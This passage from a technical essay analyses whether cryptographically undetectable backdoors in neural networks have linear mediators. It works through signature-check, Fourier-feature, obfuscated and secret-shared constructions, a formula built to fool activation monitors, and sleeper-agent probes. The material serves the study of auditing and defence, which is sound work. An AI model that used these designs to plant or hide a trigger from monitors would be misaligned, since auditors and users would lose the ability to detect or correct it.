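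The case is strong for that one component, because it rests on a proof and the component is used in practice. It shows that a secret can be hidden in a network without anything that looks like cryptography. This is harder to extend to trained weights, because the hardness comes from an untrained matrix, and the distance constraint is there to stop the trained layers from undermining it. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that other kinds of compressing matrix would also work, but they leave this open.

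A component can also be easy to learn even when some question about it is hard to answer. Multiplying by a matrix, for example, is easy to do and easy to learn, and the hard problem is a search that the network never carries out. A backdoor that checks signatures, by contrast, requires the network to perform the check itself, which is hard to learn, and the theorem gives no reason to expect gradient descent to build a network that does so.

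Recent events also give reason to doubt their confidence in the underlying cryptography. In July 2026 they wrote that neural networks had broken no standardised cryptographic scheme and that nobody expected them to. Less than five months later, US agencies reported the AI companies' discoveries. The theorem depends only on lattice problems, but forecasts about what AI will not break now deserve less weight.

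### Trained image classifiers with added noise

The closest result to a proof for a trained transformer is for image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) starts with an already trained classifier, which may be a Vision Transformer (a transformer that reads an image as a sequence of patches). The backdoor is in the fully connected layers at the end and makes the classifier assign a chosen label when a faint pattern covers the image. The resulting classifier has a conditional policy, and most of its network comes from ordinary training.

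The theorem compares the backdoored classifier with a copy of the trained one whose final layers have received random noise. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can tell the two apart with an advantage that persists as the layers grow wider, even if the tester knows the original weights. The theorem also assumes that the original classifier decides nearly all inputs by a clear margin and that the noise is too weak to overturn those decisions.

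Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copy is a fair substitute for a clean model because it behaves like the original. Any sound detector must therefore pass the copy, and a detector that cannot distinguish the copy from the backdoored model must pass that model too. The argument works if "clean" refers only to behaviour. But an auditor can also check whether the weights look like the output of training, and someone who holds the original would see immediately that the final layers had changed. A model repository could refuse every file with unexplained noise and lose few honest contributors. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. They build their own backdoor in trained image classifiers, using a direction in the model's activations as the key, but can only conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable.

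The experiments raise a further doubt, because accuracy alone could often reveal the backdoor in one network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a noisy copy of the convolutional network ResNet-18 was 86.8% accurate, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3%. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so a tester who knew what figure to expect would often catch the backdoor. A theorem about ever wider layers can be true without guaranteeing that a backdoor is hidden in a network of that size. The gap was much smaller for the Vision Transformer, whose noisy copy was 97.5% accurate and whose backdoored version was 97.3% accurate, and the trigger worked on 99.6% of images. Across all the models, three published detectors did little better than chance.

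### What is missing for an ordinary transformer

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published white-box proof for a transformer that a developer trained conventionally and released without further processing. In each existing proof, the backdoor's secret is hidden in random numbers that the honest procedure also uses, which suggests why a proof for such a transformer would be difficult.

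| Result | Honest models in the comparison | Where the secret hides | What undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any trained network or language model, after obfuscation | The obfuscator's random choices | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | The first layer's weights | Nothing beyond the constraints on the network |
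| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers plus noise | The noise | Sparse PCA is hard |

Some randomness of this kind is unavoidable. If a training procedure made no random choices, a given data set would lead to exactly one set of weights, and an auditor with the data could rerun the training and compare. If a backdoored model's weights matched, the honest model would have the same backdoor. If they differed, the auditor would see the difference. This is one reason to agree with Kalavasis and colleagues that white-box undetectable backdoors are unlikely to exist for every training procedure.

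Training a language model does involve random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the examples. A proof that used these choices would have to account for their effects throughout honest training. Eggen and colleagues think a proof for their classifiers would probably require the description of trained weights that is still missing. Collins and colleagues built the Fourier-feature backdoor with ordinary numerical software and no cryptographic tools, but their network had only one hidden layer, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives further training.

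An auditor may also know more about a real language model than these theorems allow for. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) considers an auditor who has a fine-tuned transformer, the base model it came from and as few as five clean fine-tunes of that base. The auditor looks for signs of a trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. The paper's finding that the trigger is legible there is compatible with every theorem above, because an attacker who works only through fine-tuning doesn't choose the random numbers or rewrite the weights to hide signs of the trigger.

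## What does a trigger built from several features do to a linear direction?

The white-box proofs rely on a secret hidden in random numbers, but a trigger with no secret can also be hard to capture with one direction because it combines several features. Suppose a coding assistant writes insecure code only when a request concerns payment software and also names a certain company. The model probably has a direction for payment software and may have one for the company, but neither direction alone determines whether the backdoor fires.

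### Two features and four cases

Let a be 1 if the request concerns payment software, and let b be 1 if it names the company; each is 0 otherwise. Suppose that at some layer the two features lie along perpendicular directions, so that the relevant part of the activation is the point (a, b), and that all four combinations of a and b are equally common.

The assistant's rule is a AND b, so only (1, 1) triggers it. The untriggered points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) average (1/3, 1/3), so the difference of means is (2/3, 2/3), which points diagonally between the two features. This direction separates the cases because the sum a + b is 2 on triggered inputs and at most 1 on the others. A threshold at 1.5 therefore classifies all four points correctly.

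Suppose the backdoor fires when exactly one of the two features is present (XOR). The triggered points (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (1/2, 1/2), and so do the untriggered points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The difference of means, which is the usual estimate of a mediating direction, is therefore zero and gives no direction.

No linear rule can classify all four inputs correctly, so a better estimate wouldn't help. A linear rule classifies an input as triggered when w₁a + w₂b exceeds some threshold t. Classifying (0, 0) correctly requires that t not be negative, and classifying (1, 0) and (0, 1) correctly requires that w₁ and w₂ each exceed t. Their sum then exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the rule also classifies (1, 1) as triggered, which is wrong. A linear rule can get at most three of the four inputs right, as a + b > 0.5 does.

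The cancellation depends on the four cases being equally common. If each feature appears independently in 1% of requests, they appear together in only one request in 10,000. XOR is then almost the same as "at least one is present", the difference of means is about (1/2, 1/2), and the rule a + b > 0.5 is nearly always right. An auditor who tests only on typical traffic could mistake an XOR trigger for a simpler one.

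### One layer later

A single layer of ReLU units can compute both rules. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use the first of these formulas as their starting point, and the second follows the same idea:

a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)

a XOR b = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

| (a, b) | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1), which is AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
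| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The MLP in a transformer layer can compute this sum and add the result to the residual stream. If it adds the result along a third perpendicular direction, the activation becomes (a, b, a XOR b). The triggered average is then (1/2, 1/2, 1) and the untriggered average is (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the difference of means is (0, 0, 1), which is the new direction. A single direction now captures the condition, though none did at the previous layer. If the rest of the backdoor depends only on that direction, and nothing else depends on it, the direction passes all three tests for a mediator.

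AND gives a less clean result, because the difference between the triggered and untriggered averages mixes the answer with the two input features. After the layer has added its answer, the triggered average is (1, 1, 1) and the untriggered average is (1/3, 1/3, 0). An auditor who ablates the difference, (2/3, 2/3, 1), will disturb all three. A double difference removes the input features: subtracting the activations at (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the one at (1, 1), then adding back the one at (0, 0), leaves (0, 0, 1). But the auditor then needs examples of all four combinations, and so must already know which two features make up the trigger.

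Parity extends XOR to k features, and is 1 when an odd number of them are present. If all combinations are equally common, knowing even k − 1 of the features doesn't help predict the parity, because the last one is as likely to make the count odd as even. The difference of means is therefore zero again. The best linear threshold is right in 75% of cases for two or three features and 62% for ten, and its accuracy falls towards 50% as k grows.

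Yet parity is easy to compute. A layer with k ReLU units can count the features and apply a function that zigzags between 0 and 1. For three features with sum s, the function is

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2)

which gives 0, 1, 0, 1 as s goes from 0 to 3. The answer can then occupy one direction, just as XOR did. (Whether gradient descent would ever find such weights is a separate question.)

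### Removing an ingredient

An auditor who intervenes at too early a layer may remove one component of the trigger instead of the whole trigger. In the AND example, ablating the payment-software feature turns (1, 1) into (0, 1) and stops the backdoor, so the feature passes the necessity test. But the assistant also needs that feature for ordinary requests. Without it, the assistant might fail to encrypt card numbers, which would violate the requirement that normal behaviour stay the same. The feature also fails the sufficiency test, because adding it does not activate the backdoor unless the request names the company.

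The diagonal direction has similar side effects. Ablating it moves (1, 1) to (0, 0), which stops the backdoor, but it also moves (1, 0) to (1/2, −1/2). An ordinary payments request then has half of its payments feature and a negative amount of the company feature, which no natural input would produce. Ablating relative to the untriggered average is gentler and moves (1, 0) only to (5/6, −1/6). That may be close enough to the original point for the rest of the model to work normally, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

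If the trigger is the XOR of two features, a and b, removing one feature doesn't disable the backdoor. When an auditor sets a to 0, the backdoor fires whenever b is present, so it stops working on (1, 0) and starts working on (1, 1). Adding a fixed vector can't activate the backdoor on both (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the formula gives 1 only when a + b is 1. The vector would have to raise the sum by 1 for the first input and lower it by 1 for the second.

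All these problems arise before the layer that combines the features. An auditor who suspects a compound trigger should therefore test several layers, and shouldn't conclude from a failed test at an early layer that the backdoor has no mediator.

### When one layer computes many combinations

So far, each combination has had its own ReLU units and its own perpendicular direction. Language models probably have too few units and dimensions for this. Researchers think these models represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. It works if only a few features are present at once, because nearly perpendicular directions then interfere only a little. But m features form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so as m grows, any network would soon have too few units to give each pair its own.

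Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer can compute all the pairs with far fewer units, a number that grows only as a power of the logarithm of m. In their construction, each unit is connected to a random subset of the features and activates when at least two of them are present. Averaging the units connected to both a and b gives an estimate of a AND b. Other features sometimes activate a few of those units, but the estimate stays close to the correct value as long as few features are present at once.

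That power is the eighth, however. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate that it is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. The naive method, with one unit per pair, would take 5 × 10¹¹ units. But the formula also divides by the square of the permitted error, so for an error of 0.1 it gives more units than the naive method, if its unknown constant is ignored. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow without limit, and gives little indication of how a real network would handle a pair.

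Small trained networks give a better idea of what gradient descent does. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a layer of 1,000 ReLU units to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. Unlike in the theoretical solution, every unit contributed to every output. Reweighting the same units gives XOR or any other rule for two inputs.

Training doesn't always lead a network to share units between functions. In another toy problem, 50 units have to compute 100 functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced a trained network's apparent success at this to a quirk of the set-up that mixed the inputs into the target, rather than to shared units, as researchers had first thought. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*,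 removed the quirk. When they trained the network in the usual way, to minimise the squared error, it learned only half the functions. When they penalised the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well, using five to seven shared units for each. They then took the activity that one input produced and placed it on another input's units. In every pair they tested, the network's strongest output became the one for the second input.

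A backdoor trigger may therefore have a direction even if no neuron is dedicated to it. Because this direction overlaps with others, ablating it will slightly change the values of other feature combinations, so the requirement that normal behaviour stay unchanged can only hold approximately.

### Do language models represent XORs?

Language models can have linear directions for combinations of features they have no obvious use for, so a strange direction isn't necessarily a sign of a backdoor. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) set out to show that models don't represent arbitrary XORs, and found the opposite. The test used statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", half of them negated, with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. The XOR was whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appeared, which is of no obvious use. Yet a linear probe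 on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B could read it from the final full stop with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. A probe limited to the directions for "Alice" and "not" would have reached 75%, because it can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly.

Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features readable. Since XOR is a + b minus twice the AND, readable XORs might be a by-product of having many units, even if the model has no use for them. One of Marks's controls counts against the simplest version of this explanation. After shuffling LLaMA's weights, Marks could still read "Alice" and "not", but a probe for their XOR reached at most 75% accuracy, so the trained weights matter. A commenter on Marks's post suggested that a model writes feature a slightly differently when b is present,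 because the two computations compete for the same attention heads and units. That would leave a faint but consistent trace of the XOR. This fits Marks's plots, where the XOR showed up only in minor components of the activations.

The effect may not be universal. Another commenter tried to combine "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes for each feature alone were over 90% accurate, but a probe for their XOR reached only 75%. The commenter called this preliminary, and the two experiments were not exactly comparable.

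Unused XORs can also make a detector unreliable. Suppose an auditor trains a probe for payment software using only requests that don't name the company. On that data b is always 0, so a and a XOR b are the same, and the probe could learn either. When a request names the company, they have opposite values. Newgas found in the toy network that reading an XOR takes larger weights than reading a single feature, so the usual training methods, which penalise large weights, will tend to favour the single feature. This may be why probes often work on new data despite the XORs.

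Some XORs are useful to a model, and negation is the clearest example. "Grass is not green" is false because the underlying claim is true and the sentence negates it, so a statement's truth is the XOR of whether the underlying claim is true and whether it is negated. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, confirmed in Llama-2-7B that truth and negation share a small subspace. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) presents each fact in four forms (true or false, affirmed or negated) and applies the double difference described above to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In that model, a single truth axis ranked true statements above false ones about 94% of the time, compared with about 99% for a full linear probe, so one direction carried most but not all of the readable information.

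These results concern what can be read from a model, whereas Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested what models use. They gave Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim had to be true, had to be false or was undetermined. If the two sentences describe the same event, the answer is "false" when exactly one is negated. If they describe different events, negation shouldn't matter. The models have to compute an XOR and also decide whether it applies, which is at least as complicated as the assistant's trigger.

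Both models largely followed this rule. When Qwen was given three assumptions, adding or removing "not" in the relevant one shifted its preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same edit to an irrelevant one. Doan and colleagues then searched for 64-dimensional subspaces that carried each part of the computation. They replaced an activation's component in a subspace with the one from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. For the claim's negation, this worked in 88% of cases in Qwen and 77% in Phi, even on the least favourable control. For the assumption's negation, the figures were 70% and 68%. They also found a subspace for the XOR itself, but its effect transferred less well between prompts where the events matched and prompts where they didn't.

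This is good evidence that ordinary training can put a nonlinear combination into a small part of the residual stream and that the model then uses it. That part has 64 dimensions, 1.6% of Qwen's 4,096, but this is still more than one direction, and the researchers found it using labelled examples and a correct guess about the rule. Negation is also common in ordinary text, whereas a trigger is rare by design. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cautions that finding a linear representation of one feature doesn't justify expecting one for another.

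### A backdoor with no unusual activity

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger's features might instead watch for internal activity that ordinary inputs rarely produce. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers this idea for formulas made of AND and OR gates. A monitor would record the pair of values entering each gate and flag the input if any pair would be very unlikely on a random input. The paper presents a formula, found by Thomas Read, that defeats such a monitor.

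With four features, the honest rule is x₃ AND x₄. The backdoored formula is

(((x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₄)) AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄)) AND x₃

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two ways to get a 1: either x₃ and x₄ are both 1, or x₁, x₂ and x₃ all are. The first is the honest rule. The second adds something new only when x₄ is 0, so the two formulas disagree on a single input, (1, 1, 1, 0). On that input, the gates behave as follows:

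| Gate | Values entering it | Share of random inputs with the same pair | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: x₂ AND x₄ | 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2: x₁ OR gate 1 | 1, 0 | 3/8 | 1 |
| 3: gate 2 AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 3/8 | 1 |
| 4: x₃ AND x₄ | 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 5: gate 3 OR gate 4 | 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 6: gate 5 AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 5/16 | 1 |

The final output is 1 where the honest rule gives 0, yet every gate received a pair of values that it receives at least a quarter of the time. With only four features, the trigger is moderately rare, at one input in 16. The pattern extends to any number n of features, where the trigger is one input in 2ⁿ. For n = 40, that is about one in a trillion, yet every gate still receives every possible pair on at least an eighth of random inputs.

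The monitor fails because of how the formula is wired. An equivalent formula could first check whether x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are all 1, and the gate that completed this check would almost never output a 1 except on the trigger. Read's version spreads this check over the whole chain. When xₙ is 0, the result passed along the chain stays at 1 only if every feature so far has been 1, so a monitor that compared this running result with xₙ would catch the trigger, although no gate receives both. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting a formula into a more revealing form before monitoring it.

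Checking a language model's neurons or directions one at a time for rare values is not guaranteed to find a backdoor, because a designer can build one whose parts are all often active on ordinary inputs. Read's formula is an example of such a design, but it is not evidence that backdoors installed by training have this structure.

An auditor learns more by intervening on the formula than by watching it. Forcing gate 3 to 0 reduces the formula to x₃ AND x₄, which removes the backdoor and changes nothing else. Gate 3 therefore passes two of the three tests for a mediator. It fails the sufficiency test, because forcing it to 1 changes the answer only when x₃ is 1 and x₄ is 0. In a longer formula, an auditor without the trigger might notice that the corresponding gate is often 1 on random inputs, yet switching it off never seems to matter. This clue would be much weaker in a language model, since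 Marks's XORs suggest that trained models contain many combinations that can be read but that the models don't use.

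## Does an undetectable backdoor lack a linear mediator?

An undetectable backdoor does not necessarily lack a linear mediator. Undetectability is defined by comparing two ways of producing models, while a mediator is defined for a single model with fixed weights. Neither definition refers to the other, so any link between them would have to come from how a particular backdoor works. The papers that introduce these backdoors were written to prove undetectability, not to look for mediators, so answering the question requires working through the constructions.

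### The signature check has an exact mediator

In the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the check runs alongside the original classifier, and a selector at the end chooses between them. Let n be the classifier's own label (1 to approve a loan, 0 to refuse it), r the label that the input requests, and s the accept bit, which is 1 only if the signature is valid. Two ReLU units are enough for the selector:

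output = ReLU(n − s) + ReLU(r + s − 1)

The second term vanishes when s is 0, leaving n as the output, and the first term vanishes when s is 1, leaving r.

The coordinate that holds s, just before the selector, passes all three tests for a mediator exactly. Ablating it on a triggered input changes s from 1 to 0 and restores the classifier's own label. Ablating it on an untriggered input changes nothing, because s is already 0. Adding 1 to it on an untriggered input makes the network output r, just as a valid signature would.

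Only the necessity test needs a triggered input. Anyone with the weights can set s to 1 by hand and watch the triggered behaviour, even though no efficient procedure can find an input with the same effect.

The mediator also exists slightly earlier in the network. Goldwasser and colleagues note that any signature check can be written as many small checks, each on a few bits, followed by one large AND. If there are 100 small checks, the AND accepts when their results add up to 100. The direction that raises all 100 results equally also passes the three tests. Removing it brings the sum to 0, adding enough of it takes the sum to 100, and ordinary inputs fail the AND with or without it.

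Before the small checks, no fixed vector can trigger the backdoor for all inputs. In the paper's lattice-based version, each small check tests whether a number is close to a multiple of a fixed q. Suppose q is 16 and the number is 3 for one input and 8 for another. Adding 13 turns the 3 into 16, but it turns the 8 into 21, which is not close to any multiple of 16. The mediator therefore appears only partway through the network.

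Someone without the key would have great trouble finding this mediator from examples. They can't compute a difference of means, and methods that look for directions along which activations vary will miss the coordinate, because s is 0 on every input they can supply. Gradients are little help either, because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the derivatives for the weights inside the check are zero on ordinary inputs if the check ends in a ReLU or threshold unit. But anyone with the weights can still read the check directly.

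### The Fourier backdoor reverses every feature

In the Fourier-feature network, adding the key k to an input x changes the hidden activation from φ(x) to −φ(x), up to a small error. The activation therefore moves by −2φ(x), which is a different vector for every input.

For example, suppose a network has three features φ and output weights w = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and it approves a loan if the score w · φ is positive.

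| Input | Features φ | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | Approve |
| A plus key | (−0.9, −0.5, −0.5) | −0.7 | Refuse |
| B | (0.7, −0.5, −0.5) | −0.7 | Refuse |
| B plus key | (−0.7, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | Approve |

The key moves A's activation by (−1.8, −1, −1) and B's by (−1.4, 1, 1). Along w, the only direction that affects the decision, these shifts are opposite, −1.4 for A and +1.4 for B.

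Suppose an auditor has all four inputs and computes a difference of means. The ordinary average is (0.8, 0, 0) and the triggered average is (−0.8, 0, 0), so the difference lies entirely along the first feature. That feature detects the trigger perfectly in this example, since it is positive on ordinary inputs and negative on triggered ones. But its output weight is 0, so the network does not use it, and removing it changes none of the scores.

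The direction w carries the decision, but ablating it sets all four scores to zero, which disables the classifier along with the backdoor.

No other choice of directions can do better, however many the auditor removes. Ablation is linear, so if it maps φ to u, it maps −φ to −u. An input's scores with and without the key therefore remain opposite. If the ordinary input keeps its correct label, the triggered one still gets the wrong label.

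Ablating relative to an average does not avoid this, because the two scores then add up to the same number for every input. Repairing the labels would require that sum to be positive for loans the network should approve and negative for those it should refuse.

The sufficiency test also fails. Adding a fixed vector to the hidden activation changes every score by the same amount. Reversing A's decision requires lowering the score by more than 0.7, and reversing B's requires raising it by more than 0.7, so no fixed vector can reverse both. The backdoor therefore provably has no linear mediator at the hidden layer.

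This is because the network never computes whether the trigger is present. Collins and colleagues call their implementation "branch-free" because no step in its calculation checks for the key.

An auditor who knows this design can calculate the difference of means without any triggered inputs, because it equals −2 times the average over ordinary inputs. But the same calculation on a clean network gives a vector that looks just as ordinary, so the auditor can't use it to tell whether a key exists.

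### The key as a direction in the input

The result is different at the input, where the key is always the same vector k. An input x and its triggered version x + k differ only along k, so removing that direction makes them identical and they must receive the same label. Whether that label is correct depends on how much ordinary inputs vary along k. If they hardly vary, removing the direction leaves them almost unchanged, and k is a mediator at the input.

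The ReLU version of the backdoor comes close to meeting this condition. Its ordinary inputs have length 1. If they have 10,000 coordinates and no tendency to lie along the secret direction, their component along it is typically about 0.01. Removing a component that small should change the label only for inputs already very near the threshold. Adding a vector of length 2 along the secret direction, as in the earlier example, moves inputs well past the threshold.

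The direction therefore passes the three tests, but passing the sufficiency test means less because a random vector of the same length would often cross the threshold too. The necessity result is more specific to this direction, since removing a random direction from a triggered input leaves the backdoor working.

This mediator is also hidden from someone who has all the weights. If an efficient procedure could recover the secret direction, an auditor could efficiently detect the backdoor by checking whether the weight vectors have unusually large variance along that direction. This would contradict the assumption that sparse PCA is hard.

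For the Fourier network, the condition is that ordinary inputs vary along the key by no more than a few hundredths. A shift of 0.05 leaves the old and new features about 95% correlated, so most labels should stay the same. When the condition holds, the backdoor has a mediator at the input but not at the hidden layer.

### An obfuscated network need not expose a switch

Kalavasis and colleagues begin with a circuit much like the signature backdoor. In the language-model version, the output comes from a malicious model if a check succeeds and from the honest model otherwise. Before the obfuscator rewrites the circuit, one wire carries the accept bit, and that wire is a mediator.

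Indistinguishability obfuscation promises nothing about the values on internal wires, so the accept bit need not survive as the value of any of them.

For the language-model version, the theorem implies a stronger conclusion, that the released network cannot hold the accept bit in a single coordinate. If it did, a tester could force each coordinate in turn to 0 and then to 1, run a few prompts each time, and see whether the network began to behave like the malicious model. With a million coordinates, this would take two million short trials, which still counts as an efficient test. The honest network would not begin to behave like the malicious model, because its developer never put that model into it. The tester could therefore tell the two networks apart, which the theorem rules out even for testers who already know how the malicious model behaves.

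The same reasoning applies to any list of candidate directions that an efficient procedure can produce. The obfuscated language model might still have a direction that switches on the malicious behaviour, but no efficient procedure could find it without the secret. This argument is much weaker for the classifier version, because the triggered behaviour is a single fixed output, and forcing a coordinate near the output layer could produce it in an honest network too.

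With secret sharing, a network can use a bit without exposing it. The network stores the accept bit b as two shares, a random-looking bit t and the XOR of t and b. It has to compute t from the input in a way that looks like a coin flip to anyone without the secret. The shares are (0, 0) or (1, 1) when b is 0, and (0, 1) or (1, 0) when b is 1. The average is (½, ½) in both cases, so the difference of means is zero, and neither share alone gives any information about b.

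Ablating only one share makes the backdoor fire on about half of all ordinary inputs, because the other share is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when a later layer recombines them. Ablating both shares gives (0, 0), which always means "not triggered", so it stops the backdoor and leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged. An auditor who knew where to look would therefore need to remove only two directions. If the backdoor used 500 shares instead, removing 499 would still leave one random bit, and 500 directions are too many to call "a few" in a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions.

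Once a layer recombines the shares, the bit has its own direction again. But a designer can delay this for a long time, because cryptographers know how to carry out whole computations on shares and recombine only the final output. Real obfuscators are much more complex and need not use shares. The example only shows that a policy can depend completely on a bit that no single coordinate encodes.

### Finding the direction and finding the backdoor

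Collins and colleagues argue that white-box undetectability rules out a check tied to the key anywhere in the model's computation. This is true of Fourier-feature networks, because an honestly trained one contains no check, so the presence of one would be obvious. But a variation on the proof by Kalavasis and colleagues shows that the claim does not hold for every honest model.

The proof uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. An honest developer could build a dormant override into every model that switches on when the generator turns 100 bits of the input into a particular 200-bit string, R. The honest developer picks R at random. The generator can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so the chance that even one input can switch on the override is less than one in 10³⁰. A dishonest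 developer picks a secret seed and sets R to the generator's output for that seed.

No efficient algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of R, so none can distinguish the two models, even with all the weights. Yet the accept bit can be stored in a publicly known coordinate, and in the backdoored model it passes all three tests. An auditor can find the direction immediately and still be unable to learn whether any input activates it.

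This honest developer is contrived, since few people would put a useless check into every model. Kalavasis and colleagues need obfuscation so that their honest models can omit the check. But the example shows that a white-box undetectable backdoor can have an exact mediator in plain view.

Reconstructing the verifier is therefore a different task from detecting a backdoor, producing a trigger, or removing the behaviour without identifying the verifier, a distinction Kaneko (2026) makes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. With the signature backdoor, for example, someone with the weights can copy the verifier and locate the mediator but cannot produce a trigger.

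Researchers can sometimes find a useful direction without triggered inputs. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic described linear probes for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger. The probes classified prompts as safe or dangerous, but their small, generic training sets contained no special knowledge of the sleeper agents. This approach could work if the backdoor uses something the model already represents, such as a general contrast between safe and dangerous behaviour. The accept bit of a signature check has no such connection to ordinary inputs, so generic examples would not reveal it.

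The backdoor of Eggen and colleagues is an extreme case of a direction that can be found from ordinary data. They train a linear classifier to separate a network's activations for two classes of image, and keep only the largest entries of the resulting direction. They then alter the weights to amplify that direction, and compute a pattern that pushes an image along it from one class into the other. They argue that such directions exist in every trained network and that an attacker only has to identify them.

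Anyone with pictures of both classes could find roughly the same direction, but they could also find it in a clean network. The direction is also unlikely to pass all three tests, because ablating it would remove much of what the network uses to tell the two classes apart.

### Four combinations

A backdoor can be undetectable or detectable, with or without a linear mediator, and all four combinations have an example.

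| | Has a linear mediator | Has no linear mediator at the layer named |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | Signature check, from the accept bit onwards (hidden only from people who query the model); dormant override with a secret seed (hidden even from people with the weights) | Fourier features with a long key, at the hidden layer (hidden even from people with the weights) |
| Detectable | A check for one common word that sets a single coordinate | Fourier features with a key that changes one input coordinate, at the hidden layer |

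The bottom-right example is a poorly hidden version of the Fourier backdoor. A key that changes a single coordinate has length 2 under the paper's formula. For its dot product with every weight vector to be close to a half-integer, the weights on that coordinate must all be close to ±0.25, ±0.75, ±1.25 and so on. An auditor who plots the weights one coordinate at a time will easily see the gaps between these values. The key still reverses every feature, so the hidden layer has no more of a mediator than with a well-hidden key.

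The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues does not fit in the table, because there is no changed behaviour to mediate. The obfuscated language model's place in the table is uncertain, because the theorem rules out only mediators that people can find efficiently.

A backdoor can be undetectable and still have a linear mediator that methods working with directions can reach, as the signature check and the dormant override show. Both verifiers are highly nonlinear functions of the input, but each outputs a single bit, and the rest of the network uses only that bit. Lacking a linear mediator also doesn't make a backdoor undetectable, since the one-coordinate Fourier key leaves no direction to ablate at the hidden layer but is easy to detect.

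A failed search is also weak evidence that no direction exists. With the signature check, every search that relies on ordinary examples will fail, even though the mediator is exact. With the ReLU backdoor, even an efficient search of the weights should fail. Kaneko makes the related point that a defender who has labelled triggered examples but uses only a linear probe is limited by a weak choice of method, not by a limit in principle. To show that a layer has no mediator, an auditor needs an argument that covers every direction at once, like the change of sign in the Fourier network. An auditor searching for an unknown backdoor can't make such an argument, because it requires knowing how the backdoor works.

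## Can an undetectable backdoor still be caught in use or removed?

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to stop the backdoor from working. The undetectability theorems are only about telling whether a model has a backdoor, and the tester in Goldwasser and colleagues' definition never sees a triggered input. For some of Bogdanov and colleagues' deep networks, even unlimited computing time would barely help a tester detect the backdoor.

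The bank with the loan classifier could instead try to detect whether an application contains a trigger before processing it, or try to change the classifier so that any triggers stop working. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses "static detection" for examining a model on its own and "dynamic detection" for examining it together with a particular input.

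An auditor can't feasibly tell that a model contains the dormant override from the previous section, but they can easily detect triggered inputs and remove the backdoor. The accept bit is in a known coordinate, so the auditor can flag a triggered input by reading that coordinate. They can also hold it at zero in every model they receive, which removes the backdoor if there is one and otherwise changes nothing. Both methods depend on knowing where the accept bit is.

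### A game about a single input

Christiano and colleagues use a game between an attacker and a defender to study the task of flagging an input. The game starts from a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all networks of a certain shape.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x′ from that distribution.
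3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f̃ from the same class. It must disagree with f on x′, and may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random ordinary input or f̃ with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs, and has to say which pair it is.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. For a given ε, a class is defendable with 99% confidence if a single method wins at least 99% of the time against every attacker.

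The trigger x′ has to be picked at random after the attacker commits to the original function f, because a defender who sees only a function and an input can't tell whether the function's output on that input has been changed. Suppose each function accepts one password and rejects everything else. An attacker who knew x′ in advance could choose an f whose password is x′ and an f̃ with another random password. The rules allow this because the two functions disagree on only two inputs, one of which is x′. The defender would then receive a function with a random password and a random input that it rejects, which is exactly what an honest pair looks like. In effect, the attacker would have removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one.

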